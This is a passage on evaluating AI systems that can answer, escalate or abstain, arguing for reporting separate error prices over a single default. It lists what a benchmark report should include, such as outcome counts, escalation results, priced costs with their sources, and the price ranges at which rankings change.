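The loss from using a default error price depends on how far it is from the user's own. A company that relied on the $50 ranking and chose B instead of C would lose $60 if its errors cost $150 each, and $13,660 if they cost $1,000 each. The separate figures therefore seem more useful than a default, because each company can apply its own prices. A benchmark can still offer a default ranking beside them, as long as it states the price used and shows at what prices the order changes.

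### What to report

- **Counts of every outcome:** right and wrong replies from the system, escalations and abstentions, with clarifying questions and silent halts listed separately.
- **Results after escalation:** how many escalated tasks people settled correctly, how much time they spent, and how long customers waited. If nobody measured these, the report should say so and not enter a zero.
- **Prices with their sources:** the amount, where it came from, its date and who bears the cost, including whether staff cost the same when they have nothing to do.
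- **The range over which the ranking holds:** the values at which the preferred system changes, with at least one test in which two prices change together.
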